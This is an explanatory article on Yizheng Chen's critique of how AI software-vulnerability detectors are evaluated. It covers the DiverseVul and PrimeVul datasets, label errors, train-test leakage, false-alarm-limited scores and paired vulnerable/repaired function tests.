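# Yizheng Chen's critique of how AI vulnerability detection is measured

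## Who is Yizheng Chen, and what did her first study of vulnerability detectors find?

Yizheng Chen is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who studies how well artificial intelligence finds security flaws in software, and how well researchers measure this ability. Since 2023, she and her co-authors have built datasets for vulnerability detection, the task of deciding whether a piece of code contains a security flaw, and have argued that many published scores overstate what the detectors can do. Their argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse, that the tests were bad and that the models were bad. Evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other, because a faulty test can make a model's score too low as well as too high.

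Chen earned her doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology, held research posts at Berkeley and Columbia, and joined the University of Maryland as an assistant professor in autumn 2023, according to the university's institute for advanced computer studies (UMIACS, 2023). In 2025 the US National Science Foundation awarded her about $573,000 over five years to make code-writing AI models safer (University of Maryland, *Chen Receives NSF CAREER Award to Improve Security of AI Coding Tools*, 2025).

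Her earlier work dealt with malicious software. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of Android apps and then ran it on newer ones. Its F1 score, a combined measure of missed threats and false alarms on which 1 is perfect, dropped from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. The apps had changed, because malware authors add new functions and disguise old ones, and ordinary developers publish updates. Researchers call this concept drift. Chen and her co-authors proposed a system that picks the apps it is least certain about each month. Analysts label those apps, and the classifier trains again on the larger set. With 200 labels a month, it missed 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the best earlier method.

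That study also had a measurement problem. In *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) reran the experiments and found that roughly 10% to 40% of the test apps were identical to apps in the training data, in the numerical form that the model receives. When they removed those apps and rescored everything, Chen's method still beat its rivals on F1, but on the newer of the two datasets, with 50 labels a month, its lead shrank from about 16 points to under 3.

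### One function, one answer

Most research on vulnerability detection uses a narrow version of the task, in which the model receives a single function (a named block of code within a program) and answers "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed five years of papers and found that nine in ten defined the problem this way. The functions in Chen's first study come from C and C++ programs.

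A model needs thousands of labeled examples to learn from, and experts label them slowly. Labeling Devign, an earlier dataset, by hand took about 600 hours of work. Researchers therefore usually take their labels from the public history of open-source projects. When developers fix a security flaw, they record the change as a commit. Researchers collect these vulnerability-fixing commits and label the old version of every changed function as vulnerable. They label the new version as harmless, along with every function in the same files that the developers didn't change. This takes less work than labeling by hand, and it works as long as developers who fix a flaw change only flawed functions.

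To see how researchers score the answers, suppose a detector examines 1,000 functions, of which 50 are vulnerable. It flags 60, and 30 of those flags are right.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 30 of 60, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of flaws found: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of vulnerable functions missed: 20 of 50, or 40%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless functions flagged: 30 of 950, or 3.2%.
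- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or 54.5%.

Plain accuracy is of little use here, because this detector is right about 950 of the 1,000 functions, and so is a detector that never flags anything.

### DiverseVul

Chen's first study of vulnerability detectors, *DIVERSEVUL* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023), appeared in October 2023. The researchers wanted to build a larger and more varied dataset and find out what difference it made. They chose two of the 29 security issue trackers they looked at and followed the links from issue reports to commits. Some links led to the commit that caused a flaw instead of the one that fixed it, so the researchers dropped links whose surrounding comments contained phrases such as "first included". They also checked by hand every commit that changed ten or more functions.

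This left 7,514 commits from 797 projects. The group extracted 18,945 functions labeled "vulnerable" and more than 300,000 labeled "harmless" from these commits, covering 150 CWEs, the standard categories of weakness, such as out-of-bounds read. Of the 797 projects, 295 appeared in none of the five earlier datasets that the group used for comparison. The group then merged all six datasets into a pool of 523,956 functions, about 8% of them vulnerable, and split it at random into 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

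They compared 11 model architectures. One of them, ReVeal, is a graph neural network that works on a graph of the function's syntax and of the paths that control and data take through it. The other ten are language models, which process the code as text. They are variants of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, general-purpose models of the time, and several already had some training on source code. The group trained each architecture three times, once on CVEFixes (the largest earlier dataset), once on all five earlier datasets, and once on those five plus DiverseVul. They then ran all 33 resulting models on the same test.

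NatGen, a descendant of T5, did best, with an F1 score of 47.2%, precision of 51.8%, recall of 43.3% and a false positive rate of 3.5%. Its accuracy was 92.3%, but a program that called every function in the pool harmless would score about 92.1%.

In a project of 20,000 functions, nearly all of them harmless, an FPR of 3.5% means about 700 false alarms. If 20 of the functions were vulnerable, a detector with NatGen's recall would find eight or nine of them, and a developer would work through some 80 false alarms for each one found. Half of the flags were right in the test set, but about one function in 13 was vulnerable there, a far higher share than in this hypothetical project. Chen and colleagues concluded that deep learning was not ready for vulnerability detection, because few analysts would tolerate hundreds of false alarms.

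More training examples of a flaw did not reliably make it easier to find. CodeT5 Base, another of the better models, caught 34% of out-of-bounds writes, the most common category in training. It caught only 18% of use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, although these made up more than 5% of the training examples. The highest detection rates were for rare categories such as cross-site scripting, but those rates are based on a dozen test cases or fewer, so they are weak evidence of which flaws are easy to find.

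### Projects that the models had never seen

A random split puts functions from the same project in both the training and test data, but people usually want to run a detector on code it wasn't trained on. Chen and colleagues therefore held back 95 whole projects, retrained the models on the rest, and tested them on the 95. CodeT5 Small's F1 score fell from 49% on projects that also appeared in its training data to 9.4% on the new ones, and no model did well on the new projects. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for eight of the 11 architectures; the last two columns show models whose training data included DiverseVul.

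| Model | Random split, trained on CVEFixes only | Random split, trained on all datasets | Unseen projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal (graph network) | 12.8 | 29.8 | 8.7 |
| RoBERTa | 8.5 | 35.0 | 4.4 |
| CodeBERT | 11.7 | 37.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-2 Base | 10.6 | 33.0 | 6.0 |
| PolyCoder | 10.8 | 32.0 | 11.4 |
| T5 Base | 9.6 | 42.3 | 9.7 |
| CodeT5 Small | 16.3 | 45.1 | 9.4 |
| NatGen | 11.8 | 47.2 | 9.3 |

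Part of the drop in F1 comes from the test set, because F1 depends on how common flaws are. The study's precision, recall and FPR imply that only about one function in 27 was vulnerable in the unseen projects, half the share in the random split. Even if CodeT5 Small had kept its random-split recall and FPR, its F1 would have fallen from 45% to about 35%. The remaining drop of about 25 points reflects worse detection, mostly because recall fell from 42% to 7%. Chen and colleagues suspected, but did not establish, that the models had learned coding habits peculiar to the projects in the training data.

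They tried three repairs. The best was class weights, which penalize mistakes on vulnerable functions more heavily during training, in proportion to how rare those functions are. This raised CodeT5 Small to 17.2% on the unseen projects, but it still missed more than four in five flaws. Its FPR also rose from 1.8% to 3.2%, which means about 650 false alarms instead of 360 in the project of 20,000 functions. Drawing training examples evenly from every project, so that large ones would not dominate, made results slightly worse.

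Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) later found a comparable gap with different data in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*. They trained a model called UniXcoder on BigVul, one of the datasets in Chen's pool. It scored 0.776 on held-out BigVul functions but 0.519 on a separate, manually checked benchmark. Training on a cleaner dataset raised the benchmark score to 0.767. At least some of the models' apparent weakness may therefore come from their training data, although the cleaner dataset and the benchmark also resembled each other because the group selected both for flaws visible within one function.

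### The hopeful half of the study

*DiverseVul* also reported an encouraging result for language models. Many researchers at the time expected graph networks to perform better, because the graph gives the model expert knowledge about how programs work. When trained only on CVEFixes, ReVeal, a graph network, had a higher F1 score than seven of the ten language models. With all the data, every language model scored higher than ReVeal. Chen and colleagues took this as a reason to invest in language models, but conceded that the comparison was arguably unfair because ReVeal had 1.3 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the language models had between 60 million and 220 million.

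The other encouraging finding concerned pre-training, the general training a model gets before it learns a specific task. Training models to predict missing or upcoming pieces of code, much as they are trained on English text, helped little, but tasks designed for code seemed to help a lot. CodeT5 had learned to pick out the names of variables and functions and to fill them in when they were missing. NatGen had also learned to turn deliberately awkward code back into the kind a person would write. CodeT5 Small, the smallest of the language models, outscored T5 Base, which is more than three times its size. In *Robust AI for Security*, a talk at Maryland that December, Chen (2023) called such code-specific pre-training "a promising research direction" and presented the trouble with new projects as an important challenge.

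The two points conflict more than the talk's abstract suggests. The evidence for code-specific pre-training comes from the random split, and the advantage disappears on the unseen projects. There, CodeT5 Small and NatGen score slightly below plain T5 Base, and CodeBERT, whose pre-training included no C or C++, comes first. ReVeal, which was last in the random split, beats three of the language models. All these scores are so low, and the differences so small, that the new ranking is weak evidence too. A reader in 2023 could not firmly conclude from these experiments which design to build on.

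More data also had mixed results. Adding DiverseVul to the older datasets raised F1 in the random split for seven of 11 architectures, by 2.4 points on average, but did not help the CodeT5 models. On unseen projects, it helped ten of the 11, though their scores started very low. Chen and colleagues suggested that collecting more data might no longer improve results on familiar projects but might still help on unfamiliar ones.

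### From one dataset to a general critique

The scores are now out of date. The largest language model in the study had 220 million parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, and none of the 11 models could explore a project, run code or test whether a suspected flaw was real. In November 2026, the journalist Otto (2026) described in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* finding a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 websites. It took six hours, with two free AI models and no coding experience. Nothing in the 2023 results would have led anyone to expect this, although a single success doesn't establish a false positive rate.

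This way of testing has outlasted the models, though GraphCodeBERT, one of the 11 models Chen tested, still serves as a baseline beside newer language models in *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026). Researchers still publish benchmarks made of single functions, and *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) lists several, the latest from 2026. It therefore still matters whether such benchmarks measure anything useful.

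Chen co-wrote a second paper, *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which makes three criticisms of the standard benchmarks. First, many labels are wrong, because developers who fix a flaw often change harmless functions in the same commit. Second, test data leaks into training, because copies of one function land on both sides of the split and a random split lets a model train on newer code and then be tested on older code. Third, the tests are unrealistic, since accuracy and F1 do not reflect how rare flaws are in real software or how much work false alarms create for the people who must check them. *DiverseVul* had already shown signs of all three problems. Chen and her co-authors had checked a sample of its "vulnerable" labels by hand and found that only 60% were correct. They had also noticed that their filter for duplicates missed copies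 with different spacing, and their random split did not show how a model would perform on a new project.

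## How do wrong labels and leaked test data inflate the scores?

Fixing one vulnerable function can give harmless functions the wrong label. Suppose a function copies a user's name into a space that is too small, so a long name overwrites other memory. The developer adds a length check that needs an extra argument, so every function that calls this one has to change too. The developer also tidies the indentation of another function in the same file. All these edits go into one commit, so every edited function counts as vulnerable, although only the first one was.

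Chen and colleagues sorted such errors into three types. The changes to the calling functions are consistency edits, which harmless code needs to keep working after the fix. The new indentation is an irrelevant edit. In the third type, the flaw is real but spans several functions. A race condition, for example, arises when two parts of a program use the same data at the same time, and each part can look correct by itself. A model given each function separately may be unable to recognize the flaw.

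### What the audits found

To find out how common these errors are, the group read 50 "vulnerable" functions from DiverseVul and 50 from three older datasets combined, along with the related commits, CVE descriptions and developer discussions. A year later, Ding and colleagues audited further datasets by majority vote of three annotators. The table shows, in percent, how many "vulnerable" labels were right and why the others were wrong.

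| Dataset | Right | Flaw spans several functions | Consistency edit | Irrelevant edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 94 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| DiverseVul | 60 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| CVEFixes | 51.7 | 10.3 | 17.3 | 20.7 |
| CrossVul | 47.8 | 13 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
| BigVul | 25 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 50 |
| Devign | 24 | 18 | 0 | 58 |

SVEN has the most accurate labels because experts checked its functions one by one, but it has only about 1,600 functions, half of them vulnerable, from nine categories of weakness.

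Devign's last place was surprising because people had labeled it too. In 2023, *DiverseVul* credited it with "high quality labels" without auditing them. Three of that paper's five authors, including Chen, also worked on the 2024 paper that put the labels' accuracy at 24%. Devign's annotators had judged whole commits, and the dataset then gave every changed function its commit's label. Many of the commits had nothing to do with security. One removed old code for checking memory leaks, and Ding and colleagues suspect that keywords in such commit messages misled the annotators. Devign supplied up to 11,888 of the 41,377 "vulnerable" functions in the pool behind the 2023 scores. If the audited rates hold across that pool, only about 40% of its "vulnerable" labels were right.

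Croft and colleagues audited Devign in 2023 and judged 80% of its labels correct, compared with 24% in Ding and colleagues' audit. Ding's team attributed the gap largely to their own stricter criteria, since Croft's team also accepted functions that merely call a vulnerable one or contain only part of a flaw. But Ding's breakdown suggests that these criteria explain less than half of the gap, because accepting every flaw that spans several functions would raise the 24% only to 42%. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about whether the commits fixed security flaws at all.

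The audited samples are also small. BigVul's widely repeated 25% label accuracy seems to rest on 8 correct labels out of 32. This count is inferred from its four published percentages, which exactly match 8 correct labels and three groups of 5, 3 and 16 wrong ones. If so, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 13% to 42%. The audits can show with confidence that label accuracy differs between SVEN and BigVul, but not between CVEFixes and DiverseVul.

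### How a wrong answer key can raise a score

Wrong labels should lower the score of a good detector. If only a quarter of BigVul's "vulnerable" functions are vulnerable, a perfect detector would flag that quarter and nothing else. Its precision would be 100%, its recall 25% and its F1 score 40%. Even at the top of the confidence interval for that share, its F1 would be about 59%.

StarCoder2, a code language model with 7 billion parameters, scored 68.3% on BigVul when Ding and colleagues tested it. To score that high, it must have flagged at least 52% of the functions labeled vulnerable. The audit suggests that only about half that many were actually vulnerable, so unless the audit sample was very unrepresentative, the model was reproducing some of the dataset's mistakes. It could do this if the mistakes followed a pattern. Chen and colleagues noticed that many of BigVul's irrelevant commits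 came from Chromium and Android, and a model may learn to recognize such code without learning anything about security.

### Copies and time travel

A model can also score well by remembering functions from its training data. Ding and colleagues searched the training data for exact copies of the vulnerable functions in each test set, ignoring differences in spacing. They found copies for 18.9% of these functions in CVEFixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. For example, two commits in Devign addressed the same CVE, and one copy of the function ended up in the training data and the other in the test set. BigVul contains some functions twice with opposite labels, once as the vulnerable version and once as the repaired one, which confuses a model instead of helping it.

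Exact copies can account for only a small part of BigVul's high scores. If a model found 70% of the flaws, including every copied one, it would still find about 66% of those left after the copies were removed. Slightly altered copies may matter more, but this count excludes them.

The other leak is training on code that is newer than the test code, which Ding and colleagues call "time travel." A detector in real use has to judge code written after it was trained, but a random split can put the repaired version of a function in the training set and the vulnerable version in the test set. Developers also tend to fix every occurrence of a mistake the same way in one commit, and a random split scatters those near-identical fixes across both sets.

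### How PrimeVul tries to fix this

Ding and colleagues built a new dataset, PrimeVul, from the commits in BigVul, CrossVul, CVEFixes and DiverseVul. They left out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security. They built PrimeVul in four steps.

1. They removed all spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function and computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the remaining text. If the fingerprint was the same before and after a commit, only the formatting had changed, and they discarded the function. They also kept only one function per fingerprint. This catches the differently spaced copies that the filter in *DiverseVul* had missed.
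2. They labeled a function as vulnerable if it met either of two rules. Under the first, called ONEFUNC, it had to be the only function that a security commit changed. The second, NVDCHECK, uses the US government's National Vulnerability Database, where experts describe each CVE. The description had to name the function, or name its file, in which case the function had to be the only one that the commit changed in that file.
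3. They labeled the repaired versions as harmless, along with the unchanged functions from the same commits, and dropped every commit in which no function met either rule.
4. They sorted everything by date. The oldest 80% became training data, the next 10% served for tuning, and the newest 10% became the test. Functions from the same commit always stayed together.

PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions from 755 projects. In samples of 50 functions, ONEFUNC's labels were 86% accurate and NVDCHECK's were 92%, a difference of only three functions. PrimeVul's labels are nearly as accurate as SVEN's, and it has almost 17 times as many vulnerable C and C++ functions.

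The rules favor small, self-contained repairs. A flaw whose fix touches ten functions is included only if the database names one of them or its file. Li and colleagues remarked that this may reduce realism. The audit also covered only the "vulnerable" labels. Some functions labeled harmless may contain undiscovered flaws, and a detector would lose points for flagging them.

### From 68% to 3%

Ding and colleagues then trained five code language models on BigVul and tested each on both datasets. They also trained the same models separately on PrimeVul. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

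| Model | Parameters | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 60 million | 64.93 | 5.82 | 19.70 |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 62.88 | 4.49 | 20.86 |
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 65.46 | 1.94 | 21.43 |
| StarCoder2 | 7 billion | 68.26 | 3.09 | 18.05 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 7 billion | 67.30 | 1.91 | 19.61 |

When trained on BigVul, StarCoder2 found about 12 of the 695 vulnerable functions in the PrimeVul test set and raised about 70 false alarms. After training on PrimeVul, it found about 85 and raised about 160. These counts are estimates calculated from its accuracy and F1 scores. Its accuracy was 97% both times.

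The middle column is strong evidence against BigVul as a test, because a score of 68% on BigVul was almost no help in predicting how the model would do on newer, better-labeled code. It is harder to tell which of BigVul's faults was to blame, because Ding and colleagues changed the labels, the copies, the dates and the share of vulnerable functions all at once.

The easiest difference to adjust for is the share of vulnerable functions, which was 2.7% in PrimeVul's test set and about twice that in the usual version of BigVul. If StarCoder2 had kept its BigVul recall and false positive rate on PrimeVul, its F1 would have fallen from 68% to between 55% and 60%. That accounts for around ten points of the 65-point drop. The rest could come from wrong labels, leaked test data or the passage of time, since software changes over the years, as Chen had already seen with Android malware.

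Retraining on PrimeVul removes the mismatch between training and test data, but the scores recover only to about 20%. This suggests that the models are weak as well as that BigVul is flawed, though the models had only 5,574 vulnerable functions to learn from. To check whether the rarity of flaws was hampering training, Ding and colleagues tried class weights, the fix that had worked best in 2023, on UniXcoder. They penalized mistakes on vulnerable functions up to 40 times as heavily. F1 rose slightly, but under a strict limit on false alarms the model still missed about 90% of the flaws. They also tried contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent vulnerable and harmless functions as differently as possible. The better of two versions raised F1 from 21.4% to 24.5%. More examples or a different kind of model might still do better.

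### Evidence from other groups

Others had doubted these datasets before Chen and her co-authors did. Chakraborty and colleagues, who built ReVeal, argued in 2021 that detectors often reach the right answer through features unrelated to the flaw. Croft's team judged Devign less harshly but found serious problems in other datasets. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) summarizes the team's results across several datasets as 20% to 71% of labels wrong and 17% to 99% of samples duplicated.

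*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* comes close to the experiment that Ding and colleagues left out. Li and colleagues split each dataset at random in the first version, from July 2025, and by date in the final version, for a software engineering conference in April 2026. UniXcoder's accuracy on BigVul was 77.6% with the random split and 66.7% with the dated one. On CVEFixes it fell from 71.3% to 51.2%, where guessing would give 50%. On PrimeVul, which Ding and colleagues had already cleaned of copies, it fell only from 54.9% to 53.8%. The final version also trained for at most 10 passes through the data instead of 50, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if training on data newer than the test data had been raising the older scores.

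BenchVul, the benchmark in that study, covers the 25 weaknesses ranked most dangerous by MITRE, which maintains the CWE list. Merging overlaps reduced these to 21, each with 50 vulnerable functions and their 50 repaired versions. Where real examples ran out, language models wrote new ones, and seven researchers who checked a sample judged 92% of the pairs correct. For training, Li and colleagues built TitanVul by merging seven public datasets and removing duplicates. One language model then assessed each supposed fix, a second criticized the assessment, and a third weighed the two. This cut 304,726 pairs to 38,548, and in a manual check of 400, 94% were genuine security fixes.

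The next table shows the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, after training on each dataset. Half of the functions in every test are vulnerable, so guessing gives 50%.

| Training data | Labels right (%) | Tested on the same dataset | BenchVul, real code | BenchVul, C/C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25 | 70.3 | 49.3 | 51.7 |
| CVEFixes | 51.7 | 51.8 | 83.7 | 74.6 |
| DiverseVul | 60 | 53.8 | 65.4 | 76.3 |
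| PrimeVul | 86 | 53.9 | 54.5 | 74.0 |
| TitanVul | 94 | 59.0 | 88.1 | 78.2 |

BigVul gave the highest score on its own test and the lowest on BenchVul, which supports the main criticism of it. The table gives less support to the idea that cleaner labels always make better training data. PrimeVul scores poorly on real code overall, but it contains only C and C++, while BenchVul mixes languages. On C and C++ alone, the four datasets other than BigVul score within about four points of each other, although their label accuracy ranges from 52% to 94%. Very bad labels ruin the training, but above that level a larger dataset may make up for some noise, since DiverseVul has about three times as many pairs as PrimeVul. TitanVul's lead also calls for some caution, because it and BenchVul were built from the same seven sources with similar filtering by language models.

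Li and colleagues found an even larger gap with another dataset, Real-Vul. Every model they trained on it scored above 96% on Real-Vul's own test and about 50% on BenchVul. Real-Vul's harmless examples are ordinary functions from the same projects, not repaired versions of the vulnerable ones. A model can do well on such a test by learning what kind of code tends to have flaws, even if it can't tell whether a given function has one.

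The study also suggests that existing datasets can make a model look worse than it is. GPT-4.1, a general language model from OpenAI, was not trained on any dataset's labels, so it couldn't have learned their mistakes. It scored between 50% and 54% on six of the seven public datasets, but between 62% and 66% on the real code in BenchVul. Bad labels can't be the only reason, because PrimeVul was among the six. BenchVul also leaves out flaws that can't be seen within a single function, which makes it a fairer but also easier test for a model that is given only one function.

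### The leak that dates do not stop

Splitting data by date controls which labeled functions researchers train a model on, but not which public code and text were used in its pre-training. PrimeVul's test functions come from open-source projects, so the pre-training data may already include them, their repairs and perhaps articles about the flaws. Chen and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. They couldn't measure its effect, but thought it unlikely to matter much for their own models, most of which were pre-trained on code without descriptions of which code was vulnerable.

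This leak is a minor concern for the low scores on PrimeVul, since memorized answers would have raised them. It matters more when a newer model scores well. Korda and Evron, of the security firm Knostic, cite research on other software benchmarks in which models passed up to 4.9 times as often on leaked samples as on unseen ones. They add that the file names in the Juliet test suite, a set of more than 80,000 artificial programs, reveal the type of flaw.

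One remedy is to disguise the test code, as Chen and her co-authors later did by renaming variables in a benchmark called SecRepoBench. Korda and Evron instead gave up benchmarks and ran their own tool on eight open-source projects to look for unreported flaws. A model can't have memorized the report of an unknown flaw. But nobody knows how many such flaws the projects contain, so this kind of test can't show what share of them the tool missed.

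## Which scores would show that a detector is useful?

Even with accurate labels and a split by date, a benchmark can mislead if it uses the wrong score. PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 harmless ones, so a program that always answered "not vulnerable" would be right 97.3% of the time. StarCoder2 was right 97.02% of the time after training on PrimeVul, and the other four models did slightly worse, so all five had lower accuracy than a program that finds no vulnerabilities.

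Ding and colleagues also reject the F1 score. It combines missed flaws and false alarms into a single number, but they do different kinds of harm. A missed flaw may let an attacker in, while too many false alarms lead developers to ignore the tool. If one detector found 85 of PrimeVul's 695 flaws and raised 70 false alarms, and another found 200 flaws and raised 1,105 false alarms, both would have an F1 of exactly 20%, although few teams would consider them equally useful.

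Even a useless detector can get a high F1 on a balanced test. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a detector tested on equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul. It notes that flagging every function would give an F1 of 0.67 and a false positive rate of 100%. On PrimeVul's full test set, where vulnerable functions are much rarer, the same strategy would give an F1 of about 0.05.

### A limit on false alarms

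Ding and colleagues proposed the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S) instead. A fine-tuned model gives each function a number and flags those above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. To calculate VD-S, researchers set the cutoff so that the model flags no more than a fixed share *r* of the harmless functions, and then measure the share of flaws it misses:

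VD-S = FNR at FPR ≤ *r*, with *r* = 0.5%

A lower VD-S is better. StarCoder2 scored 89.64% on PrimeVul, which means it found about 72 of the 695 flaws and raised up to 126 false alarms. This is poor but much better than chance, since flagging functions at random under the same limit on false alarms would find three or four flaws. In a project of 20,000 functions with 20 flaws, StarCoder2 would find about two of them and raise up to 100 false alarms.

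VD-S can also change which model looks best. On BigVul, StarCoder2 had the highest F1 of the five models but missed 69% of the flaws at the allowed false-positive rate. UniXcoder's F1 was about three points lower, yet it missed only 62%.

Ding and colleagues chose the 0.5% limit by judgment, not from data on how many alarms developers tolerate. A team guarding a critical system might accept more, especially if it could check alarms automatically. They conceded that the acceptable rate varies and that a different limit would change the exact scores, but expected the general conclusions to hold. They published no results for other limits, though their figures for CodeT5 allow a partial check. Calculating from its accuracy and F1, the model found about 106 flaws at its ordinary cutoff and raised about 274 false alarms, an FPR of 1.1%. Under the 0.5% limit, it found 70 flaws. Roughly doubling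 the FPR therefore helps, but the model still misses 85% of the flaws.

VD-S also requires a detector that outputs a graded score with an adjustable cutoff, so it doesn't work for a chatbot that answers only "yes" or "no".

### Telling a flaw from its repair

Many security fixes change only a buffer size, a data type or a single check, so the repaired function looks almost the same as the vulnerable one. Ding and colleagues therefore also tested models on 564 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions that shared at least 80% of their text. The model classifies each function separately and succeeds on a pair only if it gets both right. It fails if it labels both vulnerable, labels both harmless, or reverses the two labels.

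StarCoder2 got 2.3% of the pairs right. It flagged 10.5% of the vulnerable functions and 9.4% of the repaired ones, but only about 0.6% of all harmless functions in the full test set, a figure inferred from its accuracy and F1. The model had apparently learned to recognize the kind of function that ends up needing a security fix, but could barely tell whether the fix had been made. That might still help a reviewer decide where to look first, but the pair score doesn't measure this.

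The group used the pairs to test two larger models from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tried a prompt with two solved examples and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, and they also fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The table gives the results in percent. Its last column is the percentage of right pairs minus the percentage of reversed pairs.

| Model | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called harmless | Reversed | Right minus reversed |
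|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 5.67 | 13.83 | 77.84 | 2.66 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 6.21 | 4.79 | 83.51 | 5.50 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 1.24 | 5.32 | 90.96 | 2.48 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.14 | 71.63 | 21.45 | 1.77 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 12.94 | 54.26 | 24.47 | 8.33 | 4.6 |
| Random guessing | 22.70 | 26.24 | 26.42 | 24.65 | −2.0 |

Ding and colleagues concluded that even the best of these results was no better than a random guess. GPT-4 got a much smaller share of pairs right than random guessing would, which is odd for a model that could read the code.

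A random guesser treats the two functions in a pair independently. It gives them different answers half the time, and half of those pairs come out right, so it should score about 25%. GPT-4 gave different answers for only 120 of the 564 pairs, because the two functions were nearly identical. It got 73 of those right (61%) and reversed the other 47. A detector that always gave both functions the same answer would score zero, even if it were good at picking out dangerous code in general.

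GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning flagged 67.2% of the vulnerable functions and 62.6% of the repaired ones. It flagged only the vulnerable version in 73 pairs and only the repaired version in 47. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 50, so the model had some ability to tell the two apart. That ability was far too small to be useful, since a developer who fixed a flaw would usually get the same warning again.

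The pair score can also mislead in the other direction. With step-by-step reasoning, the share of pairs GPT-3.5 labeled correctly rose from 5.67% to 6.21%, but the share it labeled backwards rose faster, leaving almost no sign that it could tell the two versions apart.

### The flag-rate objection

Cichoń and Dmitruk raised this weakness as a general objection in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (September 2026). They tested seven models, accessed through online services, on six sets of pairs, including PrimeVul's. They also tested 61 open models with up to 36 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs from a pooled set. Every model received the same prompt and judged each function three times, and the majority answer counted.

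Across the seven models, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both functions in a pair. The correlation between F1 and the share of pairs a model got right was only 0.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had or shared the highest F1 on five of the six sets, but got only 8% to 12% of the pairs right on those five. On the pooled set, it flagged both functions in 82% of pairs.

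To separate flag rate from skill, Cichoń and Dmitruk compared each model with an imaginary detector that flags any function with probability *p*, whatever the code says. Its expected results are:

- both called vulnerable: *p*²
- both called harmless: (1 − *p*)²
- both right: *p*(1 − *p*)
- reversed: *p*(1 − *p*)

A detector that guesses at random gets, on average, as many pairs right as reversed, so subtracting the reversed share from the right share gives zero whatever its flag rate. This difference, which they call the net score, also equals the share of vulnerable functions flagged minus the share of repaired functions flagged. For GPT-4 in 2024, it is 67.2% minus 62.6%, or 4.6 percentage points. *AEGIS* had already used the same measure under another name in March 2026.

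On the pooled set, 65 of the 68 models got less than 25% of the pairs right, but 30 of the 68 had a net score clearly above zero. The new score also changed how some models ranked. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 20.7% of pairs right, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got 17.7%. But Qwen reversed 11.2% of pairs and Opus only 1.9%, so Opus had the higher net score, 15.8 points to Qwen's 9.5.

Technical details of the test had little effect on the pair score. Having another language model interpret the answers, instead of reading a fixed verdict line, changed the score by 0.1 points for the median model. Raising GPT-5.2's output limit from 1,024 tokens (word fragments) to 32,768 increased its score by about two points, which is within the margin of error.

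The two researchers also looked inside the models for information that the models' answers did not reflect. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes the code. On pairs of similar length, the classifier ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one 78% of the time for the median model. For the six models whose answers were scored the same way, the answers ranked the vulnerable version higher only 50% to 57% of the time across all pairs. The classifier's result doesn't establish that the models recognize flaws internally, because it relied on code that repairs add and was close to chance where a repair removed code.

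Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend publishing all four outcomes and the net score with its margin of error, and never F1 or accuracy alone. They would rank one model above another only if the difference is larger than chance would explain. Their objection to F1 is strongest for balanced tests like theirs. On PrimeVul's full test set, flagging nearly everything would give a very low F1, so the objection does little to weaken Ding and colleagues' comparison of F1 scores on BigVul and PrimeVul. But the objection is a reason not to treat GPT-4's 12.94% as proof that the model was only guessing.

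Zibaeirad and Vieira found a similar pattern in the Linux kernel, using 417 pairs of their own. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, no model's overall accuracy exceeded 52.1%, where guessing gives 50%, but the models failed in opposite ways. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96% of the older vulnerable samples and cleared under 5% of the repaired ones, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 6% and cleared 94%. Fine-tuning often changed how many samples a model flagged without making it better at telling vulnerable code from repaired code. Llama 3.1 flagged about 31% of the vulnerable samples before fine-tuning on PrimeVul and 1% afterwards, and the share of repaired samples it cleared rose from 68% to 98%. Most of these models were small or already old, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

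### Pair scores in 2026

PrimeVul's pairs are now a common test, and most recent studies use the 435 test pairs in the public release or a sample of them. *MiST* (2026), a study of models trained on cybersecurity text, reports pair scores instead of accuracy because a model can raise its accuracy by giving one answer too often.

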